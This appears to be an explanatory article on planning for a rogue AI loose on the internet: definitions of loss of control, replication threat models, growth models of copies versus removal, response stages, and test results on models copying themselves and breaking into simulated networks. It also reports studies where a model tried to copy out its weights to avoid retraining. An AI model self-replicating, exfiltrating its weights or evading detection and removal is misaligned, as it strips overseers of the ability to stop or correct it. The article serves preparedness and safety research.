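# Contingency planning for a hostile AI system loose on the internet

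## What the scenario is and what a plan must cover

A rogue AI is an AI system that acts outside anyone's control and against human interests, whether or not it has anything like malice. Contingency planning for one that is loose on the internet means deciding in advance how people would notice it, stop it spreading, shut it down, find the copies it left behind and repair the damage. The subject belongs partly to computer security, which has long dealt with hostile software, and partly to AI safety research, which has mostly studied prevention. Gruetzemacher (2026) observes in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* that most of the work on how to respond after a loss of control had appeared within the previous year.

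The scenario starts with an AI agent, an AI model that takes actions with software tools, such as running code or using websites, without a person approving each step. Suppose a company's agent gets a working copy of itself running on a rented server in another country. The company did not ask for this and does not know the server exists. The copy makes more copies, some on rented machines and some on other people's computers without their knowledge. When one hosting firm closes an account, the copies elsewhere keep running and replace the ones it removed. Other copies lie dormant in storage and could restart months later.

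There is no public record of that whole sequence. In July 2026, agents being tested at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Dean Ball argues in Hyperdimensional's *on the loose* that the agents never left OpenAI's own machines, so somebody could have shut them down as a last resort. But the newsletter Platformer reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel thinks the public evidence is also consistent with the agents having copied themselves to machines outside the company.

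Gruetzemacher traces the worry about losing control to machines back to Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872), which the computing pioneer Alan Turing later cited when he raised the same possibility. An internet version appeared in 2018, when the World Economic Forum's yearly report on global risks included a scenario called "A Tangled Web". Its author, the former diplomat Joelle Jenny, retold it in the World Economic Forum's *AI weeds*. Nobody in the story intends harm. Engineers give useful maintenance programs more freedom one reasonable step at a time, letting them hide from antivirus software, copy themselves, move between systems and rewrite their own routines. The programs then replicate with variations, evolve, and slowly fill the world's memory and bandwidth, like weeds in an old building. Jenny expected damaged trade and governments walling off their national networks, but nothing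 close to the end of the world, and she wanted autonomous technology to come with switches for disabling it remotely. Her weeds were "low-level algorithms", much cruder than an agent that can plan, but they too would be hard to remove, because they settle into places from which people cannot clear them.

### What an AI system needs in order to run

A trained AI model is a file of numbers called weights. The file can be copied, and anyone with a copy and suitable hardware can run the model. The developer cannot remotely shut down a copy on someone else's machine. Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download. People can then modify and run these models with little oversight, as Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) point out in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a report for the research organisation RAND.

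Many agents are fairly small programs that send requests to a model whose weights are stored in a company's data center. Copying such a program is easy, but the company can refuse its requests. A system that holds its own weights doesn't depend on a company in this way, but it still needs computing power to run. Ball notes in Hyperdimensional that large language models, unlike nearly all other software, cost real money to run, because they need a great deal of computation and the electricity to power and cool the hardware. He regards this as the only limit on endless copying that is built into the technology; people would have to create any others.

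The system also needs a network connection, to reach new machines and to let its copies work together, and it needs credentials, the passwords and keys that make other computers accept its commands. Then there is money. Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, write the condition for an agent to pay its own way as an inequality:

$$\mathbb{E}[R] \geq C_{\text{inf}} + C_{\text{tool}} + C_{\text{cloud}} + C_{\text{tx}} + C_{\text{retry}}$$

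The left side is the revenue the agent can expect over some period, say a week. The right side is its spending over the same period on running the model, outside tools, rented computers and storage, transaction fees, and failed attempts. The evidence that Qu and colleagues cite on earnings is thin. One agent made about $200 in a week from more than 2,000 blog posts it generated, and in a test built from real freelance projects, a leading agent completed 2.5% of the projects. Both results date from 2025, so they are a poor guide to the models of late 2026, and Ball suspects that today's best systems may already have everything they need. The inequality also leaves out theft. A system running on hijacked computers pays no rent, so it could survive even if its business failed.

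A cryptocurrency wallet would let an agent keep funds without a bank account, but would not by itself prevent people from shutting the agent down. Some companies that sell such wallets claim that the wallets make agents autonomous. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) rejects this claim because operators can still shut down the model or the servers.

Each of these needs gives people a place to intervene. Gruetzemacher makes the same point at the scale of whole societies and lists five "survival dependencies": data centers, networks, autonomous robots, production, and power generation and distribution. He thinks an advanced AI system would need all five to function globally but could keep going in one region with only some of them.

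### Why one computer is easy to switch off and many are not

Someone who wants to switch off a single computer usually knows which machine it is, has the right to turn it off and can get to it. Qu and colleagues describe four levels of AI independence, and these advantages gradually disappear as the level rises.

| Level | What the agent can do | What stops it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Uses tools, while a human sponsor supplies the accounts, computers and money | Ending the program or cancelling its credentials |
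| 2 | Earns enough to cover its own costs, but runs on one host | Shutting down that host, however much money the agent has |
| 3 | Starts new copies on other machines and passes its memory and keys to them | Removing copies faster than new ones appear |
| 4 | Also changes its own tools and strategy when platforms act against it | No single company or authority can do it alone |

The scheme is conceptual, and Qu and colleagues list unsolved problems on the way to the top level, including reliability over long tasks and self-modification that does not break what already worked. But the break between levels 2 and 3 explains most of the difficulty. From level 3 on, responders have to find every machine running a copy, including those whose owners have noticed nothing. They then have to persuade or compel each owner to act, and the owners may be cloud companies, universities and private households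 under different laws. All of this has to happen at roughly the same time, because any surviving copy can replace those that were removed. Gruetzemacher warns that a capable system may have spread to consumer devices that official measures do not easily reach, and that acting across borders requires either other governments' cooperation or a violation of their sovereignty.

### What counts as loss of control

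Writers on this risk call it loss of control, but they define it differently. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an assessment by an international group of experts, described AI systems operating outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". The 2026 edition, which Gruetzemacher quotes and adopts, instead says that regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". This change matters for planning because it separates a terrible but recoverable case from a hopeless one, and only the recoverable case can have a response plan. Gruetzemacher argues that where recovery is impossible, the useful work is to change infrastructure beforehand so that the same event would be terrible but recoverable.

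Somani and colleagues define loss of control as the failure of human oversight to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences. Their definition applies whether or not people could later regain control. A third definition comes from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a body of 40 experts that the UN General Assembly established. According to the press release for its first thematic brief, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), people have lost control once they "cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop" an AI that acts on its own. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, as *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) quotes it, similarly refers to people losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut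 down a model".

Definitions of loss of control disagree about an agent that breaks out of a test, does damage for a week and stops when its developer cuts it off. Under the UN panel's definition, the developer had arguably lost control during that week. Under RAND's, the answer depends on how bad the consequences could have been. Under the 2026 safety report's, there was no loss of control if stopping the agent took little effort or expense. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) tries to avoid this disagreement by grading events on their severity and persistence, from "Deviation" through "Bounded" to "Strict" loss of control.

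The 2026 safety report's strict definition describes the emergency that a contingency plan is meant to handle. The looser definitions are better for deciding when to raise an alarm, because an alarm raised only once regaining control is extremely costly comes too late. Somani and colleagues ask governments to agree on one definition and on criteria for detection.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also distinguishes active loss of control from passive loss of control, as when people hand over decisions until they can no longer take them back. A rogue AI on the internet is the active kind, in which the system itself undermines the measures meant to control it.

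### Misuse and ordinary failure

A criminal who directs an AI agent to break into banks is misusing a tool, and police who find that person can hope to end the attack. No one directs a rogue AI, so police have no such person to find, though victims may be unable to tell the difference. An intermediate case is a person who releases an agent on purpose and then gives up control of it, which the Singapore Consensus document also counts as a route to loss of control. Ball says he has met people, some of them well funded, who intend to do this, either as a kind of performance art or because they are convinced that software can never be unsafe. Arresting them afterwards would leave the copies running. Qu and colleagues point to a partial exception, in which all the copies draw on a single wallet that the releaser set up and that person could still hinder them by withdrawing the money.

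A hostile AI system also differs from ordinary faulty software because it pursues a goal. Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'* quotes a passage from the UN panel's brief that contrasts a system that gives a wrong answer through ignorance or accident with a capable system whose actions consistently serve a goal that conflicts with its user's intentions. Engineers can often fix the first kind by making it more competent, but doing the same to the second can strengthen the unwanted behavior. A faulty program also tends to repeat its error, while a system pursuing a goal may try another route when responders block the first.

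Writers define "rogue" differently. Samuel Hammond, whose distinction appears in Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident*, reserves the term for an AI that has escaped its servers and acts to evade human control, and calls anything less misbehavior. Ball also applies it to the agents of July 2026, and uses "sovereign" for systems that no owner can unplug. Under either definition, the hard case for planners is a hostile system spread across machines its developer does not control.

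### The stages of a response

Computer-security teams work through an incident in stages. The 2012 guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology starts with preparation, followed by detection and analysis, then containment, eradication and recovery, and finally a review. Gruetzemacher adapts this sequence to AI and makes verification a separate step.

**Preparation** has to settle who may order which measure, on how much evidence, and what operators should do if they cannot reach those people. Somani and colleagues found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control incident should trigger an emergency response. Some measures need less political agreement than others. Gruetzemacher argues that operators could install circuit breakers now, whereas plans for deliberately shutting down networks or power require authorization at the national security level. Circuit breakers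 are safeguards that disconnect systems automatically and reset quickly, like the rule that halts US stock trading when prices fall steeply.

For **detection**, a plan must specify which warning signs to watch for and who reports them to whom. According to Somani and colleagues, detection now relies on tests before release and developers' own monitoring, with little independent checking. These methods cover the developer's machines, but a hosting firm or a victim would more likely see the first sign of a copy elsewhere, and would need to know whom to call.

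**Verification** means deciding whether an incident was caused by a rogue AI, a criminal using an AI tool or a fault, and how sure to be before acting. Waiting gives a rogue AI time to spread copies of itself, but acting on a false alarm could cut off hospitals needlessly. Gruetzemacher wants extremely high confidence before anyone shuts down critical infrastructure, but he concedes that reaching it may take time and that some incidents could move faster than people can decide.

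**Containment** stops the system from spreading or acting, without necessarily destroying it. Officials must choose what to disconnect and how much harm to bystanders to accept. They may not know which machines the system depends on, so they may have to disrupt many that have nothing to do with it. Somani and colleagues add that containment may fail if the system gains control of significant resources before anyone detects it.

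**Eradication** means removing every copy that could start again, and officials must decide when to lift the restrictions. Gruetzemacher warns that if they do so too early, the threat will return at nearly its old size. A contained system might still be running and trying to persuade people to release it, or it might have left dormant copies on ordinary people's devices, which would be hard to rule out because dormant copies produce no visible network activity. The surest remedy he offers is to leave some infrastructure disconnected indefinitely or replace it. He doubts anyone would do so unless the damage had come close to threatening humanity's existence.

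**Recovery** requires deciding what to restore first and under what supervision. Gruetzemacher suggests restarting data centers in a restricted "safe mode" until checks are complete. He would judge the recovery by its speed and by whether governments kept functioning and people kept their options open. Preparing for this last stage also affects the earlier ones, because officials who know that food, medicine and power supplies can survive an outage are more likely to order a shutdown while it could still work.

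## How an AI system could spread, and when removal would outpace it

*The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (2024) describes how AI agents might keep themselves running without an owner. Clymer, Wijk and Barnes wrote it for METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. A threat model sets out an attack step by step so that defenders can see where to interrupt it. In this one, agents obtain a model's weights, earn money, acquire computing power and avoid shutdown.

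*Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (2023) defined "autonomous replication and adaptation" as an AI system making money, using it to get more computing power, and installing its own weights on new systems and improving on them. The definition deliberately left out the ability to escape from a developer, because someone might already have leaked or stolen the weights. OpenAI and Google DeepMind drew up their own threat models, all of which treat self-replication as a core capability, according to *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025).

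### The four steps, and what has changed since 2024

The weights of second-rank models have become easier to obtain. Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, report that several models with published weights could copy themselves onto deliberately vulnerable test servers. To copy itself, a rogue system built on one of the best closed models would still have to get its weights out of the developer's data center or recreate them, but it might be able to spread without doing so. Crawley and Tanaka (2026), in *Ecology of AI Agents*, point out that a population of agents can also grow by running extra instances on stolen accounts or by recruiting AI systems that are already running. Growth through stolen accounts is easier to stop because an AI company can cancel them.

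The money an agent needs has fallen as models have become smaller. Air and colleagues put the rent for one A100, a data-center graphics processor that can run the smaller models they tested, at $1 to $2 an hour, or roughly $170 to $340 a week. The agent that made about $200 in a week from blog posts could have rented one at the lowest price, with about $30 left over.

Computing power is still the tightest limit. The smaller models in those tests should also fit on top-end consumer graphics cards, but only a small fraction of the servers reachable from the internet have suitable processors. Air and colleagues think finding servers that are both reachable and vulnerable is probably the main bottleneck outside the laboratory. They gave the agents a target in their experiments, so they did not measure how quickly an agent could find its own.

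As for avoiding shutdown, each copy took 30 to 60 minutes to set up, while the median organization takes 10 days to detect an intrusion, according to a 2024 figure from the security firm Mandiant that Air and colleagues cite. The comparison is a little unfair, since the 10 days cover intrusions of every kind, and a running copy of a large model is conspicuous because it moves very large files and keeps expensive processors busy. It would stand out less at a company that works with AI all day, where both are normal.

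Developers' policies on autonomous replication have also changed. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, once treated it as a trigger for stronger safeguards, but downgraded it to a "checkpoint" in 2024 and dropped it from the relevant thresholds in 2026. OpenAI moved it to a research category that no longer delays a release. Planners therefore can't assume that a company would delay a model's release because the model can replicate itself.

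### A simple growth model

Whether a population of copies grows or shrinks depends on how fast it copies itself compared with how fast people remove it. The rates below are invented for illustration, and nobody has measured them for a real rogue AI. Let $N$ be the number of running copies, $b$ the copying rate and $r$ the removal rate, both per day and acting continuously:

$$\frac{dN}{dt} = (b - r)N, \qquad N(t) = N(0)\,e^{(b-r)t}$$

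A copying rate of 0.10 per day means each copy makes a new one every ten days on average. A removal rate of 0.25 per day means the average copy lasts four days.

| Case | Copying rate | Removal rate | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 copies, fast removal | 0.10 | 0.25 | About one copy left after 46 days |
| 1,000 copies, slow removal | 0.10 | 0.05 | Number doubles about every 14 days |
| 20 dormant copies restart after removal stops | 0.10 | 0 | Back to 1,000 in about 39 days |

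Each time is a logarithm divided by the net rate, which gives $\ln(1000)/0.15$ for the first row, $\ln(2)/0.05$ for the second and $\ln(50)/0.10$ for the third. The third row shows why dormant copies get so much attention in eradication plans. Responders could remove 98% of the population and see it return to its original size within six weeks of easing their efforts.

Dividing $b$ by $r$ gives the average number of new copies that one copy makes before someone removes it. That number is 0.4 in the first row and 2 in the second. *Reachability, Not Observation* (2026) applies a standard result to self-copying agents: if the average is one or less, the population is certain to die out, and if it is above one, the population has some probability of surviving. Chance matters most when there are few copies. At a removal rate of 0.05, a single copy and all its descendants have an even chance of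 dying out, but for 20 copies the chance is about one in a million.

Chance also affects when responders can safely stop. The figure of about one copy after 46 days is an average. If copying and removal happen at random at these rates, the probability that no copies remain on day 46 is only about 55%, and it takes about 73 days to reach 99%. Officials who ended the removal effort on day 46 would have about a 45% chance of leaving at least one copy behind.

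Mandiant's figure gives a rough idea of a realistic removal rate. If half of all copies went unnoticed for 10 days and victims removed each one as soon as they noticed it, the removal rate would be about 0.07 per day. To keep the population from shrinking, each copy would need to spread to roughly one new machine every two weeks. The time it takes to find a new machine therefore matters much more than the 30 to 60 minutes needed to install a copy on it.

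### What the model leaves out

The equation lets the population grow forever, and real hardware would run out. A common correction adds a ceiling $K$, the number of machines the system could use at all:

$$\frac{dN}{dt} = bN\left(1 - \frac{N}{K}\right) - rN$$

If $K$ is 10,000, the copying rate 0.10 and the removal rate 0.05, growth slows and the population settles at 5,000. In this version, a shortage of hardware limits the number of copies but doesn't eliminate them. Responders would still have to raise the removal rate above the copying rate to do that. They could also lower $K$ by securing or disconnecting suitable machines before the system reached them.

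A constant removal rate is also unrealistic. Crawley and Tanaka note that larger populations may be easier to detect, which would help responders. But response teams have limited staff. Suppose they can clear 250 machines a day, however many are infected. With 1,000 copies, that equals the fast removal rate in the first row. At 2,500 copies, it only matches the 250 new ones that appear each day, and above that number the population grows. I would guess that staffing matters more in the first weeks, when few people have been trained for the job, but there is no evidence either way.

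The copying rate may depend on numbers as well. In Crawley and Tanaka's version, $\tau$ is how long an attempt to add agents takes, $\kappa$ is how many new agents each existing one gains from a success, and $\mu$ is the fraction lost in the meantime:

$$\tau\frac{dN}{dt} = N\left[\kappa\,p(N) - \mu\right]$$

If agents work alone, the probability of success $p$ doesn't depend on $N$, and the simple growth model applies. If they share discoveries and divide the work, $p$ can rise with $N$. The population then has a critical size, below which it dies out and above which it grows, even though no individual agent has become more capable. Ecologists call this a strong Allee effect. If it occurs, we would learn little about ten thousand agents from a safety test on ten. Crawley and Tanaka call the theory a toy and don't offer numerical predictions. Their result depends on how much collaboration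 helps agents find new machines.

The most serious omission is that the opponent adapts. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) observes that copies better at evading detection will replace those that are worse at it, even without any planning by the AI. Suppose that, in the first row, 50 of the 1,000 copies are hard to find, so responders remove them at 0.05 and the other 950 at 0.25. The total falls to about 180 after three weeks, which responders could mistake for success, but then it rises. On day 46, when the simple model has one copy left, there are about 500, nearly all of them hard to find.

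More copying makes a variant that evades removal more likely to appear, and *Evolutionary AI Control* (2026) finds that this holds even while the population is below its growth threshold. An AI system that can plan would not have to wait for such a variant to appear by chance, because it could change its behavior as soon as it saw what responders were removing. A falling count is therefore weak evidence of success unless responders have an independent way to find the copies their usual methods miss.

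### Matching the response to the kind of incident

Gruetzemacher also bases the taxonomy in his framework on adaptation. He divides incidents that people could still recover from into adversarial loss of control, in which an AI system intentionally undermines human control, and accidental loss of control, which arises from how systems fit together. For example, trading programs might react to one another faster than anyone can intervene, or a society might come to depend on AI so heavily that its members could no longer agree to switch it off.

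A fast accident stops when someone breaks the connection that feeds it, so he recommends circuit breakers for facilities, countries and the world. These should fail safe, leaving the systems disconnected if a breaker is damaged or compromised. An adversary works against each measure, so for adversarial cases he recommends an escalation ladder, a planned series of increasingly severe responses, each needing higher authority. He borrows the idea from nuclear strategy but uses it more to keep the response proportionate than to signal resolve. Responders keep each measure in place until they have verified that the threat is gone.

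He sorts adversarial cases by how capable the system is and how deeply it has embedded itself in infrastructure.

| | Little entrenchment | Deep entrenchment |
|---|---|---|
| **More capable** | "Self-exfiltration window": the system has just become independent and has no backups yet | "Rogue AI": a power-seeking system that has prepared for countermeasures and may control money or physical assets |
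| **Less capable** | "Nuisance rogue": the system resists shutdown but can't seriously challenge containment | "ARA swarm": many modest agents that copy themselves across clouds and consumer devices |

Gruetzemacher uses "rogue AI" only for the worst of the four cases, which is narrower than the usual meaning. The growth model fits the swarm best, because there the number of copies is the problem. It is much less informative about the two more capable cases. A very capable system with three well-placed copies could be more dangerous than a swarm of thousands. Stopping a system during the self-exfiltration window depends mostly on reaching the few machines involved before it builds backups.

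The severity of the response comes in three classes, which apply to adversarial and accidental incidents alike.

| Class | What responders disrupt | Against an adversary | After an accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | At most a single facility | Closer monitoring, isolating particular systems, AI countermeasures | Automatic kill switches, required human checkpoints |
| 1 | Significant parts of critical infrastructure | Cutting networks, denying computing power, international action | Emergency shutdowns ordered by regulators, splitting up national networks |
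| 2 | Power and production on a wide scale | Shutdown despite catastrophic harm to bystanders | Shutdowns across several countries, cutting cross-border links |

Class 2 would probably disrupt food, water and medical care for billions of people. Gruetzemacher generally opposes automatic triggers for it, since a false alarm would itself be a catastrophe. But he thinks a trigger with an extreme threshold might be justified when an incident has already damaged people's ability to order a response.

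The step from Class 0 to Class 1 is a large one. Gruetzemacher thinks an incident that has spread beyond one data center is unlikely to involve just two or three, because by then the system is probably distributed. He also thinks that, without major new regulation, only developers are likely to keep an adversarial incident within Class 0. Class 1 measures could miss a swarm running on home computers.

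His rule for choosing a class is that the damage from the incident should be about as large as the damage the response would do. This is sensible for an accident that is over, but I think it's too slow for anything that is multiplying. In the second row of the growth table, a month's delay leaves about four and a half times as many copies. Officials should instead compare the damage the response would do with the damage it would prevent, most of which hasn't happened yet. The prevented damage is much harder to estimate, and officials would have to defend a disruptive shutdown based on a forecast.

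Officials would also have to know which kind of incident they were facing. Gruetzemacher describes accidental cases in which many entrenched systems coordinate in ways that resemble an attack. He acknowledges that his framework doesn't explain how to tell these cases from attacks, and that the boundaries between its classes are vague.

### Whether planning is futile against a far more capable system

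Some people think this kind of planning would not help against a system much more capable than its opponents. Such a system could read the escalation ladder in advance, prepare for every step and stay quiet until none of them could hurt it. Responders would never see a contest that they could gradually win. The best-known statement of this pessimism is Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), which concerns artificial superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. People who hold this view generally want to prevent such systems from being built. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes banning dangerous research and limiting the scale of AI training, with inspectors tracking AI chips to verify the limits. It also acknowledges that the political will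 for this does not exist.

In *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable*, a summary of their 2025 report for RAND, Vermeer and Heitzenrater reply that even a superintelligence would have to obey physics and mathematics. They imagine Alice sending Bob a secret message while an AI called AIvan tries to read it. As AIvan gains abilities, Alice and Bob add defenses, ending with a one-time pad, a truly random key that is as long as the message and used only once. Without the key, even a superintelligence that intercepted the message would learn only its length, because every message of that length is equally consistent with the intercepted text.

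AIvan could still try to talk someone into handing over the key. Vermeer and Heitzenrater answer that persuasion is uncertain and risks detection, and that defenders can require several people to approve an action. If a system had a 50% chance of persuading each of five people independently, it would persuade all five about 3% of the time. But the attempts might not be independent, since one convincing forged order could fool all five people at once.

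Gruetzemacher applies the same reasoning to loss of control. He wants planners to list the scenarios in which regaining control would be impossible, then remove the conditions that make it impossible. Robots could stop working unless they regularly received cryptographic authorization from human-controlled infrastructure, with the check built into the hardware. Power plants could keep a physical shutdown that no software can bypass, and two people might have to authenticate in person before a restart. Measures like these would make regaining control "extremely costly" rather than "impossible".

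The weak point is his stated assumption that systems now considered secure would also withstand a superintelligence. Pessimists deny this, and Vermeer and Heitzenrater offer it as a hypothesis that still needs testing. The security of a one-time pad is mathematically proven, but whether a whole country's power plants, factories and staff can be made to depend on guarantees of that kind is an engineering question. The record is discouraging, since the Stuxnet worm got into an Iranian nuclear facility whose control computers were not connected to the internet. A complete list of scenarios may not be possible either, and Gruetzemacher doesn't know which organization could manage the work.

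He also hopes that hardening would deter an AI system by making a takeover more difficult to plan. That might work on a system that has time to wait, but he notes that a system that expects its developer to replace it soon may take large risks anyway.

I find the futility argument strong for a vastly superior system that is already entrenched, but weak in other cases. It doesn't apply to a swarm of modest agents, and the models that Air and colleagues ran on a single processor are far from superintelligent. It also doesn't clearly apply to a capable system in its first hours of independence, before it has backups. But it would be a mistake to treat success against a swarm as evidence that the same plan would work against a much more capable system.

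Hardening also takes time. New authorization hardware would not affect robots already in use, and power companies can't rebuild their shutdown systems during an emergency. RAND's *Planning and Preparedness* reports a common finding across RAND's research on advanced AI: people must develop the tools and plans for a crisis long before it arrives.

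## What controlled tests show about AI systems copying themselves

How fast a rogue AI could multiply depends on what current models can do. Since 2023, researchers have told models to copy themselves or break into test networks, and counted how often the models succeed. These tests measure whether a model can do these things when told to, but provide little evidence about whether it would try unprompted.

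### Testing the steps one at a time

In 2025, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, introduced RepliBench, a set of 20 evaluations. They cover separate stages of self-replication: obtaining weights, obtaining money and computing power, installing a copy on a new machine, and keeping access to that machine. In some tasks, the model has to pass financial services' identity checks or buy computing power from a cloud provider.

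AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compares models over time on 11 of the 20 evaluations. The best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, but by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. The strongest models were better at obtaining money and computing power than at installing copies and keeping access. AISI thought these models were unlikely to succeed in real-world conditions, but that judgment predates the models that did best in later tests.

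A system that scores 60% on separate tasks could have a much lower chance of replicating, because it has to succeed at every stage. If it had a 60% chance at each of four stages, and the chances were independent, it would get through all four about 13% of the time. Retries would raise that figure. Air and colleagues report that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2025, scored above 50% on 15 of RepliBench's 20 task families when one success in ten attempts counted as a pass. Under that rule, a model that succeeds on only 7% of attempts has about an even chance of passing a task. This is a fair measure if failures have no consequences, but on the internet nine failures might alert somebody.

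### Testing the whole sequence

In May 2026, Air and colleagues at Palisade Research published tests of the entire process, from breaking into a machine to starting a working copy of the model on it. In earlier experiments, the model already had access to the target machine. In one of these, a model with published weights succeeded 70% of the time.

Most of the new runs used two simulated machines on an isolated network. One ran the agent, and the other ran a deliberately vulnerable website and had the processors and disk space a copy would need. The agent received the target's address and an instruction to break in and install a copy of the model and the software that lets it act as an agent. Nobody helped it after that. A run counted as a success if the new copy answered requests.

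The Qwen models in the table, which have published weights, copied themselves. The Claude and GPT models run on their developers' servers and have no access to their own weights, so they installed the largest Qwen model instead. Their results therefore measure skill at spreading another model.

| Model | Runs | Refusals | Working copies | Success rate, excluding refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 124 | 77 | 9 | 19% |
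| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 26 | 1 | 0 | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 31 | 0 | 4 | 13% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 59 | 11 | 16 | 33% |
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 36 | 0 | 2 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 43 | 6 | 6 | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 40 | 4 | 29 | 81% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 50 | 3 | 0 | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 (November 2025) | 127 | 42 | 0 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 82 | 46 | 12 | 33% |

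If refusals count as failures, some models' success rates are much lower, at 7% for the largest Qwen model and 15% for GPT-5.4. Leaving refusals out measures ability better, because the refusals were inconsistent and anyone who holds a model's weights can train them away. The samples are also small. Qwen3.6-27B succeeded in 16 of 48 runs, which is compatible with a true rate from about 22% to 47%.

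The Claude models rarely failed to break in. Opus 4 took full control of the target in all 36 runs but produced only two working copies. Opus 4.6, released nine months later, took control about as often and produced a working copy in 81% of the runs it did not refuse. Nearly all of the improvement was in moving and installing the model, where AISI had found models weakest in 2025.

Copies could make further copies, though less often. When Air and colleagues set copies of the largest Qwen model against new targets, 9% of attempts at the second step produced a working copy, and 6% at the third. They also gave one instruction to Qwen3.6-27B on the first of four rented machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India. It installed itself on the second machine, that copy installed itself on the third, and so on, with no human help. The chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes, and the researchers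 stopped it while the last copy could still continue. They had arranged for each copy to find the next vulnerable machine at a known address. This was a single demonstration, so it doesn't give a success rate.

Even a low success rate could be enough for a population to grow. In the simple growth model, the copying rate is the number of suitable machines an agent finds per day multiplied by its chance of success on each. If the removal rate is 0.07 per day, the rough figure based on how long organizations take to notice intruders, an agent with a 6% success rate would need to find slightly more than one suitable machine a day for copying to outpace removal. An agent with an 81% success rate would need only about one every 12 days.

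The copies in these experiments had identical weights, and *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026) points out that perfect copying does not produce Darwinian evolution. That paper's experiments start with tiny models that write the code for training their successors, which is very different from copying a file. Natural selection could still favor copies that are hard to remove, as some fear, but it would have to act on other differences between them, such as their instructions, stored memories or set-up. Air and colleagues did see the set-up vary from copy to copy.

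### Whether models try without being told

AISI reported in 2025 that it had no evidence of models spontaneously attempting to replicate. Other researchers have produced attempts by creating pressure to replicate. Air and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which more than half of the models tested tried to replicate under operational pressure. They also cite a 2024 experiment in which researchers trained Claude 3 Opus on documents indicating that it would be retrained to comply with harmful requests. The model then tried to copy out its weights in 35% to 80% of trials, compared with 0.5% in the control condition.

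These results show that particular circumstances can produce the behavior, but not how common those circumstances are in ordinary use. How common they are matters less for contingency planning, because a person could instruct an agent to spread.

### Breaking into simulated networks

The targets in the replication tests were much easier than most real ones. AISI's cyber ranges, simulated networks on which models attempt long attacks, give a better idea of whether a system could spread through an organization. One range, The Last Ones, has about 20 machines and takes 32 steps to take over completely. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to do this.

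In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the range, in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. Mythos Preview completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6, the next best model. The following month, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had finished 3 of 10. The newer version also finished 3 of 10 attempts on a second range that no model had completed before. In all these tests, the model started with access to the network, nobody defended the network, and setting off an alarm had no consequences.

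The models that did best on these ranges are closed. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found in July 2026 that the best downloadable models were 4 to 7 months behind the best closed ones, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. GLM-5.2, the strongest downloadable model, got about as far on The Last Ones as Claude Opus 4.5 had. At that lag, a downloadable equivalent of the April version of Mythos Preview would have arrived between August and November 2026. But AISI cautioned that it could not predict from this result whether open models would make the same large jump as Mythos Preview.

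By December, AISI had a much harder range, Zero Energy. It has stronger security than the earlier ranges and lacks the route that their designers had planted for models to find. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the counts as 12 of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 of 11 for GPT-6 Astra. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The median for GPT-6.2 Astra was 15.4 hours and $168, according to Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*.

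AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results do not show what the public versions would do. Tests without safeguards are more relevant to a rogue AI, because a developer's monitoring and filters work only while the developer controls access to the model.

Other conditions made the test easier than a real attack. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that a setup error gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI had intended, although they still had no login credentials. The models also had to obtain only one administrator credential. TecnoAndroid's *GPT 6.2 Astra buca una rete protetta in 5 ore* notes that the test stopped there, without checking whether they could take data out, so it measured intrusion and not copying.

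The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) quotes AISI's view that the results are "a floor, not a ceiling". That is a reasonable view of the models' skill, since larger budgets or better supporting software could improve the scores. But the models could do much worse than these results against a network with an alert security team.

### What separates a test from the internet

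Researchers have measured some of the obstacles a rogue AI would face outside a laboratory, but have only assumed the size of others.

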